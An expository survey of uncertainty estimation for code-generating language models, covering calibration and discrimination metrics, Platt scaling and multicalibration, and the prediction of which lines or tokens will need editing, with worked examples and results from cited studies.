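# Black-box and white-box uncertainty estimation for code generation models

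## What is being estimated, and what access does each method need?

Uncertainty estimation for code generation means estimating the chance that code written by a language model, or some part of that code, is wrong. The estimate is useful to programmers because generated code tends to read well whether or not it works, and checking it takes time.

A small case shows what the number has to capture. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a short exercise: shift the digits of an integer to the right by a given number of places, wrapping round at the end, and return the result as a string. If the shift is greater than the number of digits, the function should return the digits reversed. GPT-4o's program was right except for one comparison operator, a `>=` on the third line. These five lines have the same fault:

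```python
def circular_shift(x, shift):
    digits = str(x)
    if shift >= len(digits):
        return digits[::-1]
    return digits[-shift:] + digits[:-shift]
```

Shifting 12 by two places should return "12", because each digit ends up where it started. But the shift equals the number of digits, so the program takes the reversing branch and returns "21". Changing `>=` to `>` fixes this. The software company MacPaw hosts a Swift version of the exercise with five tests, and code with this fault would fail only the one that shifts 12 by two.

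### Programs, lines and verdicts

The coarsest thing to predict is whether the whole program is correct. The code above is incorrect, so a good method would give it a low probability of being correct. That probability helps with decisions about the whole program, such as whether to accept it or spend money on testing it.

A developer with a 200-line file gains little from learning that it probably contains an error. A finer target is edit likelihood, the probability that a particular line or token (a short piece of text, such as a word or an operator) will change in a repair. Gros and Devanbu take their labels from a minimal patch, the smallest change they could find that makes a failing program pass its tests. They count a line as correct only if the patch keeps all its tokens, and a program as correct only if the patch keeps all its lines. In the example, the patch changes only `>=`, so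 one token, one of the five lines and the entire program count as incorrect. An error probability that is reasonable for the program would therefore be far too high for most of its tokens.

The remaining target concerns a judgement about the code. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, showed a model a problem and one of its own programs, and asked it to answer only Yes or No to whether the program was correct. They call the answer with the higher probability the model's verdict. The verdict is correct if it is Yes for a correct program or No for an incorrect one. For example, a model that answers No about its incorrect circular-shift program has given a correct verdict.

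A model's verdict on whether its own program is correct is often wrong. Campos and colleagues sampled ten programs per problem from each of two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, and had each model judge its own. Balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate on correct programs and the rejection rate on incorrect ones, ranged from 57% to 74%, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-Coder accepted too many of its programs on one benchmark (72%, when 40% were correct), while gpt-oss accepted too few on another (45%, when 80% were correct). An estimate of whether a verdict is correct is useful for deciding when to run a check beyond the model's own answer.

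### Tests as a stand-in for correctness

Each of these targets needs a label, which nearly always comes from unit tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare its output with the expected one. A program counts as correct if it passes them all. Researchers run the tests to fit and score their methods, but the methods do not use them when predicting. Gros and Devanbu even assume that hidden tests fully define what the user wanted.

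That assumption is somewhat false, because wrong programs can pass thin test suites. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) showed this for HumanEval, a popular set of 164 Python problems with an average of 9.6 tests each. One ChatGPT program was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It passed even though it converted a list to a set before returning the result, which loses the order. Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write awkward inputs for each problem, then mutated these by data type (adding one to an integer, say, or repeating an item in a list) and compared every program's output with that of a reference solution. This raised the average to 764 tests per problem. Measured pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts at each problem the measure allowed.

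More tests do not help when the reference solution is wrong. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, found that 17 of the 164 HumanEval reference programs fail the stronger tests. In another benchmark, a reference solution had the same defect as the program it was used to check. Farrag kept only programs whose labels agreed with the strongest public tests available, but later counterexamples exposed defects in 79 Python and Java programs that had passed this check.

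Label errors like these distort any study of confidence. A method loses points, for example, when it gives low confidence to a defective program labelled "correct". When Farrag asked six current models for only a verdict, they appeared to reject 10.6% of correct programs. With corrected labels the figure was 3.7%, because many of the rejected programs were defective. However, Farrag looked for defects mainly among rejected programs, which biases the correction in the models' favour.

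Five benchmarks recur in this literature:

- HumanEval+ is Liu and colleagues' version of HumanEval, with the same 164 short Python functions and the larger set of tests.
- MBPP+ adds tests in a similar way to Mostly Basic Programming Problems, a collection of short Python tasks.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects contest problems with their release dates, so that researchers can pick ones newer than a model's training data; each has about 17 tests.
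- *BigCodeBench* has 1,140 practical tasks that call functions from 139 libraries, with 5.6 tests per task.
- RepoCod, from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?*, takes 980 whole functions from 11 Python projects, with about 314 developer-written tests each.

Benchmarks differ a good deal in difficulty. In Gros and Devanbu's data, GPT-4o solved 85% of HumanEval+ and 24% of a RepoCod sample, so a method that ignored the code and only recognised the benchmark could partly predict whether a solution was correct.

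### Vague requests and limited models

A capable model can also fail a test because the request was unclear. Suppose the circular-shift prompt had said only that the function should reverse the digits "if the shift is too large". Both `>` and `>=` would be fair readings, and any programmer would have to guess which one the hidden tests expected. This is aleatoric uncertainty, and it remains until someone supplies the missing information. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the model, and a better model can remove it. GPT-4o's actual mistake was epistemic, since the prompt stated the condition with `>`.

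Real benchmarks contain many underspecified tasks and defective reference programs. Liu and colleagues found that task descriptions often omit which inputs are legal or how the function should handle bad ones, so they added explicit preconditions (for instance, that *n* must be positive) to rule out unfair tests. Farrag examined 135 reference programs that at least one model had rejected when asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. Of these, 77 were defective and another 29 were ambiguous.

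The probability of passing hidden tests combines uncertainty from a vague request with uncertainty from a weak model. Asking the user a question addresses the first, while the second calls for a stronger model or a careful reviewer. Partly for this reason, Gros and Devanbu describe code as failing to "match intent" rather than as buggy.

### What a model produces as it writes

A language model generates a program one token at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the code so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. Generation software then picks a token and appends it to the code. The probability of the whole program is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the request and the tokens before it.

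Temperature is a setting that controls how far the choice may stray from the highest-scoring token. If token *i* has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose a model at temperature 1 gives `>=` a probability of 0.6 and `>` a probability of 0.4 on the third line of the circular-shift program. Halving the temperature changes these to about 0.69 and 0.31, and doubling it changes them to about 0.55 and 0.45. At temperature 0, the software by convention always picks the most likely token, so it writes `>=` every time and the code doesn't show that the two probabilities were close.

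Either the probability itself or repeated sampling would reveal the near-tie. Repeated sampling means sending the same request several times at a temperature above zero. At temperature 1, about four of ten programs would contain `>`. Neither method helps if the model puts 0.99 on the wrong operator. Disagreement between samples also does not identify its cause, since a vague prompt and a weak model can both produce it.

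Token probabilities describe local choices, whereas correctness depends on the whole program. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) point out in *CODE-MUE* that a model may give high probability to each next keyword while the overall logic remains in doubt. They also show that nearly identical code can behave differently. Changing a single `>` to `<`, for example, turns a function that finds the largest item in a list into one that finds the smallest.

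Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a fixed-length vector for the token, called its hidden state or activation at that layer. The vector for `>=` can carry information about the operator, the code before it and what may come next. The model computes its scores for the next token from the vector at the last layer. For a program of *n* tokens, a model with *L* layers produces *n* probabilities for the chosen tokens and *n* × *L* hidden states, each with hundreds or thousands of entries.

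Models also compute other internal quantities, such as attention weights, which set how much each token draws on each earlier one. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, preferred hidden states partly because they take a constant amount of memory per token, while attention weights take more as the text gets longer.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

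Methods differ in which of these quantities they read.

| Access | What the method reads | What it could use in the circular-shift case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Only the text the model returns | A stated confidence of, say, 80%, or the share of ten samples that contain `>=` |
| Grey-box | The text and the probabilities of its tokens | The 0.6 that the model gave to `>=` |
| White-box | Internal activations | The hidden state for `>=` at a middle layer |

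Most black-box methods for code either ask the model how sure it is (verbalised confidence) or compare several outputs for the same prompt (sampling consistency). *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) also includes methods based on explanations and on several interacting models in its classification. White-box methods for code mostly rely on a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict correctness from the model's hidden states.

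Papers define "black-box" and "white-box" differently. Ren and colleagues classify methods that read token probabilities as grey-box. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses three levels and defines grey-box as limited access to signals beyond the text. But *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) uses only two levels and counts token probabilities as white-box, as does Klassert. So a claim that white-box methods beat black-box ones may be about methods that read hidden states, or only about methods that read the token probabilities some commercial services return with their text.

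Some methods are hard to classify even with fixed definitions. P(True) is the probability a model gives to answering "yes" or "true" when asked if its output is correct. Reading that probability directly requires grey-box access, but it can be approximated from text alone by asking the question many times and counting the answers. EigenScore, one of the methods that Campos and colleagues tested, compares several sampled programs, as a black-box method might, but it needs white-box access because it compares them through their hidden states.

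Access to the model is also separate from permission to run the code. Ren and colleagues' method needs only the text of sampled programs from the model, but it runs them on automatically generated inputs to check whether they behave alike. It needs no tests written for the task, but it needs a safe place to run unverified code. Campos and colleagues consider only methods that run no code at prediction time.

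A method can also read the activations of a different model from the one that wrote the program. Outsiders cannot access GPT-4o's hidden states, so Gros and Devanbu fed code that GPT-4o had written to a small open auxiliary model with 0.5 billion parameters and trained their probe on that model's hidden states.

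## How is a confidence score judged?

Each of these methods assigns a score to a program, a line or a verdict, and that score can be judged on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a method gives each of 100 lines a 30% chance of needing an edit, about 30 of them should need one. Discrimination is how well the scores separate the lines that need editing from those that don't.

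A score can be well calibrated and still fail to separate faulty lines from sound ones, or the reverse. Suppose one in five lines of a project needs editing. A tool that gives every line a 20% chance of needing an edit is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a developer find the faults. A tool that gives every faulty line 99% and every sound line 98% separates the two perfectly, but its scores are far too high, and a developer who trusted them would edit every line.

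A reviewer with time to read ten lines only needs the scores to rank the lines correctly. The probabilities themselves matter once a team sets thresholds. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros et al., 2024) describes such a policy, in which developers skim high-confidence code, read medium-confidence code carefully and reject the rest. If the confidence is inflated, developers will skim bad code that they should have read carefully or rejected.

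### Four measures

Let pᵢ be the predicted probability for item *i*, and let yᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The Brier score is the mean squared error over N items:

B = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 means complete confidence in the wrong outcome every time. Exaggerating confidence doesn't improve a forecaster's expected score. If the true chance of an outcome is q, the expected score for predicting p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

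The q(1 − q) part makes raw Brier scores hard to compare between datasets. Very rare and very common events give almost any sensible forecaster a low score. Researchers therefore compare B with the score of a forecaster that always predicts the base rate r, the overall frequency of the event. This is the reference Brier score, and the Brier skill score (BSS) is the relative improvement on it:

B_ref = r(1 − r)

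BSS = (B_ref − B) / B_ref

A Brier skill score (BSS) of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the base rate, and a negative value is worse than that. Small positive values can still be useful. Spiess and colleagues note that the German weather service treats 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, and that the news site FiveThirtyEight reported about 0.13 for its World Cup predictions.

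Expected calibration error (ECE) looks at calibration alone. Few predictions share exactly the same value, so the calculation first groups them into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. It then takes the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of items nₘ:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |frequencyₘ − average predictionₘ|

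AUROC measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with half credit for a tie:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

AUROC ranges from 0.5 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) classes it as a ranking measure, separate from decision measures such as F1, which evaluate the yes-or-no decisions that a score produces at one chosen threshold.

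### Ten lines, two faults

Suppose two lines of a ten-line program need editing. A method gives those two lines edit probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and gives each of the other eight 0.1.

The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36 for the two faulty lines and 0.01 for each of the other eight, which add up to 0.60. Dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.06. The base rate is 0.2, so the reference score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and the BSS is (0.16 − 0.06) / 0.16 = 0.625.

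With ten equal bins, the eight sound lines share a bin with an average prediction of 0.1 and an observed frequency of 0. Their gap of 0.1 has a weight of 0.8 and contributes 0.08. Each faulty line is alone in its bin. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.6, each with a weight of 0.1, so these lines contribute 0.04 and 0.06. The ECE is the sum of these contributions, 0.18. The faulty line has the higher score in all 16 pairs of a faulty line and a sound one, so the AUROC is 1.

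Two other forecasters score the same program. One gives every line a score of 0.2. The other ranks the lines in the original order but raises the scores to 0.95 and 0.85 for the faulty lines and 0.6 for the rest.

| Forecaster | Faulty lines | Other lines | Brier | BSS | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.625 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
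| Raised | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.29 | −0.82 | 0.50 | 1 |

The constant forecaster has the best ECE, but it is useless here because it gives every line the same score. AUROC is the same for the original and raised scores, even though the raised scores imply that every line probably needs editing.

The BSS tells all three apart because the Brier score reflects both properties. Grouping lines that received the same prediction splits it into three parts:

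B = calibration error − resolution + r(1 − r)

Here calibration error is the average squared gap between prediction and frequency in a group, and resolution is the average squared gap between a group's frequency and the base rate. The original scores have a calibration error of 0.06 and a resolution of 0.16. Raising the scores increases the calibration error to 0.29 but leaves the resolution at 0.16. The constant forecaster has zero for both.

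ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Using two bins instead of ten lowers the ECE of the original scores from 0.18 to 0.06, because the faulty line at 0.4 now falls in the same bin as the eight sound lines and its error partly cancels theirs. Ten lines are far too few for a real estimate, but the same cancellation can happen in a large dataset with wide bins.

### Platt scaling

The raised scores have the right order and the wrong level, which is the easiest fault to repair. Platt scaling passes each score through a logistic curve with two parameters. Code studies usually apply it to the logarithm of the confidence:

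p′ = σ(a · log p + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The slope *a* spreads the scores out or squeezes them together, and the intercept *b* shifts them all up or down. In the ten-line program, *a* = 10 and *b* = 3 would turn 0.95, 0.85 and 0.6 into about 0.92, 0.80 and 0.11, raising the BSS from −0.82 to 0.91. Here *a* and *b* are hand-picked. In practice, a logistic regression chooses them from labelled examples, and the fitted values have to work on code outside that set.

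The AUROC is still 1 after this correction. The logarithm and the logistic curve are both always increasing, so with a positive slope the higher of two scores stays higher. (A negative slope would reverse the order and turn an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3.) Platt scaling therefore can't fix a method whose scores fail to separate good code from bad.

When a score barely predicts the outcome, the best slope is close to zero. Every corrected prediction is then close to σ(b), and the regression sets that value to the base rate. The result is the constant forecaster from the table, whose ECE and BSS are both near 0. Gros and Devanbu call this "bucket collapse". When they rescaled GPT-4o's token probabilities for predicting edited lines, the ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.01, but the BSS reached only 0.03. Because of this effect, Spiess and colleagues don't report an ECE for any rescaled measure whose BSS is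 below 0.05.

Platt scaling also needs labels, which for code means programs that someone has already tested or repaired. Spiess and colleagues fitted the two parameters on four fifths of their data and applied them to the remaining fifth, repeating this until every example had been held out once. When they drew smaller samples, rescaling could need more than 64 labelled examples to give a positive BSS, and the results kept improving into the hundreds of examples.

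Those labels need to come from similar coding tasks. When Spiess and colleagues fitted the correction for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on one set of short Python functions and applied it to another, the average BSS fell only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.12. But when they used a different measure, the total probability of the generated text, and applied a correction fitted on single-line completions to whole functions, the average BSS fell from 0.12 to −1.28. This was probably partly because GPT-3.5 got about a third of the single lines right but roughly two thirds of the functions, and partly because a total probability shrinks as the text gets longer.

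*Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?* reports a similar difficulty in real use, based on more than 24 million interactions in code editors. A general Platt correction did not consistently make confidence more useful, but corrections fitted to individual users could help when there was enough data on each user. The study judged confidence by whether developers accepted the suggestion, not by whether the code worked.

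### Pooling programs from many problems

Studies usually calculate AUROC over programs written for many problems. Some problems are much harder than others, so a method can get a high AUROC by recognising hard problems, even if it can't tell a good program from a bad one for the same problem.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC over all twenty answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5 because all ten scores are tied.

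Within-problem AUROC compares only correct and incorrect programs for the same problem, so it excludes problems whose programs all pass or all fail. Papers weight the remaining problems differently. Campos and colleagues pool the pairs from all problems, so a problem with five correct and five incorrect programs counts for 25 pairs, while one with a nine-to-one split counts for nine. Zhou and colleagues calculate an AUROC for each question and weight the questions equally.

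The size of the distortion follows from a formula in Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the two-question example, 18 of the 100 such pairs are within a question, so λ is 0.18. The within-question value is 0.5 and the between-question value is 81/82, or about 0.99, so their weighted average is 0.9.

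In a real benchmark, λ, the share of comparisons between programs for the same problem, is tiny. With N problems and an equal number of programs for each, it can't exceed 1/N. For 200 problems, at least 199 of every 200 comparisons are between programs for different problems, so the pooled AUROC would barely change if the method ranked each problem's programs at random. With only one program per problem, there are no within-problem comparisons and λ is zero. Bulut found that a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the model's reasoning reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

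Pooling can also make a good method look bad. Suppose another score gives the easy question's correct answers 0.3 and its incorrect one 0.2, and gives the hard question's correct answer 0.9 and its incorrect ones 0.8. This score ranks the answers to each question perfectly, but its pooled AUROC is 0.19, because most of the correct answers score lower than the hard question's incorrect ones. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) relates such reversals to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The paper's main results therefore average the AUROCs of separate parts of the data.

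Mixing models of different strength has a similar effect. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) examines a score that subtracts a task's predicted difficulty from an agent's ability. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often on any task. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUROC to 0.806.

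Pooled AUROC can still be useful for some purposes. A team deciding which of 200 generated functions to test first benefits from knowing which problems are hard. That knowledge doesn't help a tool pick the best of ten programs for one request, because all ten address the same problem. Campos and colleagues found that their within-problem figures were mostly well below their pooled ones, and they recommend reporting both.

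### Calibration within groups

Pooling can also hide miscalibration. Say 100 Python programs and 100 Rust programs all have a confidence of 60%, and 90 of the Python programs and 30 of the Rust programs are correct. Then 60% are correct overall, so the ECE is zero, but the confidence is 30 points too low for Python and 30 points too high for Rust.

Multicalibration requires calibration within each of a chosen set of groups, which may overlap. A program can belong to "Rust", "long" and "complex" at once, and the probabilities should be calibrated in all three groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) to protect against discrimination in predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. They proved that for any collection of large groups, some predictor comes close to this standard while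 being only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, applied multicalibration to code. They sampled ten outputs per problem, 171,420 in total, from three open models: Qwen3-Coder-30B, gpt-oss-20b and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The problems came from LiveCodeBench and two multilingual benchmarks: MultiPL-E, which translates HumanEval into 18 programming languages, and McEval, which covers 40. The starting confidence was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole output, including any reasoning. All outputs for a problem and its translations went into the same part of the data, so no method could be trained and tested on the same problem.

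The groups covered programming language, code length and complexity. Two of the group-based corrections did best:

- LINR, a linear regression, adds a constant to the confidence for each group a program belongs to, choosing the constants that minimise the Brier score. This corrects the average confidence in a group but doesn't ensure calibration at every confidence level.
- IGLB, or iterative grouped linear binning, looks for the combination of group and confidence range that contributes most to the error, fits a two-parameter correction there, and repeats. It stops when the Brier score on separate validation data no longer improves.

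The table gives the BSS for the raw confidence and for three corrections. It leaves out the DeepSeek model on LiveCodeBench because Campos and colleagues could not reliably extract its code.

| Benchmark | Model | Raw | Platt | LINR | IGLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen3-Coder | −0.543 | 0.377 | 0.463 | 0.480 |
| LiveCodeBench | gpt-oss | −0.075 | 0.187 | 0.721 | 0.764 |
| MultiPL-E | Qwen3-Coder | −0.350 | 0.064 | 0.304 | 0.221 |
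| MultiPL-E | gpt-oss | −2.073 | 0.069 | 0.115 | 0.103 |
| MultiPL-E | DeepSeek distilled | −1.634 | 0.125 | 0.242 | 0.151 |
| McEval | Qwen3-Coder | −0.243 | 0.160 | 0.297 | 0.317 |
| McEval | gpt-oss | −0.228 | 0.097 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| McEval | DeepSeek distilled | −0.670 | 0.093 | 0.447 | 0.479 |

The raw confidence was worse than the base rate in all eight cases. Platt scaling fixed that, and both group-based corrections beat Platt scaling every time. IGLB's lead averaged 0.20 but ranged from 0.03 to 0.58.

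I would not read much into the largest lead, for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench.

Most of that model's failures there were outputs with no runnable code, so a correction that uses the code's length may only be detecting missing code. Campos and colleagues excluded such outputs in a separate test on Qwen3-Coder. IGLB then had a BSS of 0.416, against 0.278 for histogram binning, which shifts each confidence bin by its average error and ignores groups. So the benefit doesn't come only from detecting missing code.

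Using groups did not always improve results either. An iterative version of histogram binning did worse than Platt scaling in seven of the eight cases. It tends to overfit because some combinations of group and bin contain few programs. Which method does better can again depend on the measure. For Qwen3-Coder on MultiPL-E, a logistic version of LINR correctly sorted 74.4% of programs into right and wrong at a threshold of 50%, compared with 61.6% for Platt scaling, but its BSS was worse (−0.039 compared with 0.064).

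A general correction can leave large errors within some groups. Campos and colleagues measured the average squared gap between confidence and correctness across the bins of each group. For Qwen3-Coder's Rust programs on McEval, this was 0.556 for the raw confidence. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.250, a typical gap of 50 percentage points, and IGLB reduced it to 0.036, or about 19 points. For Lua, Platt scaling was slightly better than IGLB (0.031 against 0.033).

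On McEval, grouping programs by programming language helped the most and grouping by complexity the least, but using language, length and complexity together gave the best result. Language and length are easy to determine for any new program. Complexity is harder to determine because the study used benchmarks' difficulty labels where available, and a developer's request has no such label.

Correcting by language also can't help choose between two Python programs for the same problem, because LINR would add the same constant to both scores and leave their order unchanged.

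## How can we predict which parts of the code will need editing?

A developer reviewing a single program has to decide which lines to read closely. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) calls this an attention allocation problem, which gets worse as AI-generated changes grow. Its tool, Spotlight, uses language models to pick out regions worth reviewing and label each as an error, a warning or information. If every line had a probability of needing an edit, a reviewer could start with the riskiest line and stop when the remaining risk no longer justified the time.

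Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to how much they have checked. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed people who write scientific code with AI and found almost no correlation between their confidence in their evaluation of the output and the number of checking strategies they used (r = 0.05). Their confidence in their evaluation correlated more strongly with their confidence in the AI tool (r = 0.33).

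### Why edits can stand in for errors

It is often hard to say which line of a failing program is wrong, because changing any of several lines might fix the program. Edits are easier to identify because we only need to compare the code before and after.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) proposed edit likelihood, the probability that a programmer will change a token, as an alternative to generation probability, the probability that the model gave the token when writing it. When a model names a new variable, many names would work, so even a good name may have a low generation probability. A tool that flags tokens with low generation probability may therefore flag the name, but a tool based on edit likelihood would not, because few programmers would bother to change it.

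### Highlighting what programmers change

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared the two using three easy exercises from LeetCode, a site for practising job-interview problems. Codex, an early OpenAI code model, wrote one flawed solution to each. Nine programmers then corrected the solutions with the help of unit tests, with six working on each exercise. A token's edit likelihood was the share of those six who changed it, deleted it or commented it out.

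One set of highlights marked the tokens that at least four of the six people had edited. Another set marked tokens with a generation probability below 0.694. This threshold highlighted 205 characters across the exercises, about the same as the 203 in the edit highlights. In an exercise on converting integers to base 7, the edit highlights marked only a "0" that Codex had wrongly added to every answer. The probability highlights marked correct keywords such as `if`, `else` and `return`.

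Thirty other programmers, all from one large American technology company, then did the three exercises, with up to ten minutes for each. Each programmer did one exercise without highlights and one with each kind of highlight, in random order.

| Average result | No highlights | Low generation probability | High edit likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per exercise | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
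| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Programmers were significantly faster with edit highlights than with probability highlights, but their speed advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). With edit highlights, they also added significantly fewer characters than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Probability highlights had no significant benefit over no highlights. The time limit probably reduced the measured effect, because 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% with edit highlights.

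Participants left only 35.3% of the edit-highlighted tokens unchanged, but people tended to edit these tokens anyway. In the condition without highlights, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that participants left 53.5% of the same tokens unchanged, so highlighting appears to have raised the share of edited tokens by about 18 percentage points. For probability highlights, the figures were 73.9% with highlights and 76.8% without, so marking a token had little effect unless programmers saw a plausible reason to change it.

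If a product learns from the edits of users who can already see its highlights, it will therefore overestimate how often they would have changed the highlighted tokens unprompted.

The 53.5% also shows how rough the original estimates were. At least four of six people had edited each of these tokens, so no more than a third should have stayed unchanged. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the gap to the small sample and perhaps the time limit. Even so, their edit model had an unusual advantage because it used data on the exact programs that participants would see. The experiment therefore shows that good edit predictions can help programmers, but not that a tool can make such predictions for new code.

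Highlights also can't mark code that is missing. Deleting the extra "0" from the base 7 program was enough to pass the tests, but the program still didn't handle an edge case. Eight of the 30 participants missed this, in similar proportions across the three conditions. The three who had edit highlights submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 without highlights and 9.1 with probability highlights. These groups are too small to show that the edit highlights made people careless, although several participants said they assumed unhighlighted code was correct.

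### Later studies with users

Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025), in *HiLDe*, tried to make highlights based on token probabilities more useful. Highlighting every uncertain token marks too many variable names and debug messages, and it misses mistakes that the model gave a high probability, such as a popular but insecure library function. Their assistant therefore uses a second model to estimate how much each alternative token would affect the program, and highlights only the choices that matter. Clicking on a highlight shows the alternatives with short explanations.

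Eighteen participants, 16 of them students, did security-related tasks in Python and C with HiLDe and with an ordinary assistant. With HiLDe, their code had 31% fewer vulnerabilities, and they took about 76 seconds to accept a suggestion, compared with 36 with the ordinary assistant. The ordinary assistant could also show alternatives, but only as whole completions without explanations, so the results don't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the explained alternatives.

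In a much larger study, *From Guessing to Placeholding*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool leaves a doubtful token blank. They examined three million code-completion interactions at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In 61% of them, users either accepted a suggestion and then edited it, or rejected it and then wrote code that was more than 80% similar. Many suggestions were therefore nearly right but wrong in a few places.

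Whether to guess or leave a blank depends on edit likelihood. Let *e* be the chance that the user will have to change the model's best guess. If fixing a wrong guess costs C_fix and filling a blank costs C_fill, guessing has an expected cost of e · C_fix, while a blank always costs C_fill. The blank is cheaper when

e > C_fill / C_fix.

If a wrong guess takes five seconds to fix and a blank takes two seconds to fill, the tool should leave a blank wherever the edit likelihood is above 40%.

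Zhu and colleagues trained models on users' edits rather than calculating *e* directly. They aligned suggestions with users' final code and replaced each mismatched token with a placeholder. The training data combined 10,000 of these examples with 5,000 suggestions that users had kept exactly. In a live test with 1.8 million interactions, the time spent reading and editing a suggestion fell by 31%, from 3.3 to 2.3 seconds, and cursor movements and edits fell by 37%. In a separate offline test, inserting placeholders wherever the token probabilities of a model without this training crossed a fixed threshold brought no net benefit.

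These results are good evidence that edit data from a real product can save users effort. But the suggestions averaged less than two lines, so we can't infer much from the results about reviewing a long program.

User edits are also imperfect labels for correctness. In an alignment like Tencent's, a variable renamed for taste counts as a mismatch, just like a wrong operator. If a user overlooks a mistake, the faulty token counts as correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues warned about both problems when they suggested training a general edit model on product data.

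### Building labels from repairs

Gros and Devanbu avoided relying on users by having stronger models repair programs until they passed hidden tests. They built their labels in six steps:

1. **Generate.** GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model, each wrote one program at temperature 0 for 1,775 problems from HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench and a sample of RepoCod.
2. **Test.** GPT-4o passed the hidden tests on 46% of the problems and Qwen on 34%. Every token of a passing program counts as correct.
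3. **Repair.** OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet tried to fix each failing program with as few changes as possible. Their prompts included details of the failing tests and, where one existed, a reference solution.
4. **Choose.** Of the repairs that passed all the tests, the researchers kept the one with the fewest changed or inserted lines.
5. **Fall back.** If no repair passed, they compared the program with the reference solution. If there was no reference solution either, they discarded the program.
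6. **Mark.** They split both versions into tokens and aligned them with difflib, a standard Python tool for comparing sequences. A token counts as kept only if it matches the repaired version and the repair inserts nothing immediately before it.

This produced patches for 61% of the 2,120 failing programs. The repair models supplied 82% of the patches, and reference solutions supplied the rest. Including the passing programs, the dataset has 1,368 programs from GPT-4o (about 152,000 tokens) and 1,355 from Qwen (about 120,000 tokens).

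The table shows how many tokens of GPT-4o's programs changed on average, with the share of the program in brackets.

| Benchmark | Failing programs | Repaired by a model | Tokens changed | Compared with reference | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25 | 22 | 7.5 (16%) | 2 | 25.0 (47%) |
| MBPP+ | 83 | 54 | 10.8 (18%) | 26 | 54.6 (71%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 694 | 293 | 97.3 (46%) | 0 | – |
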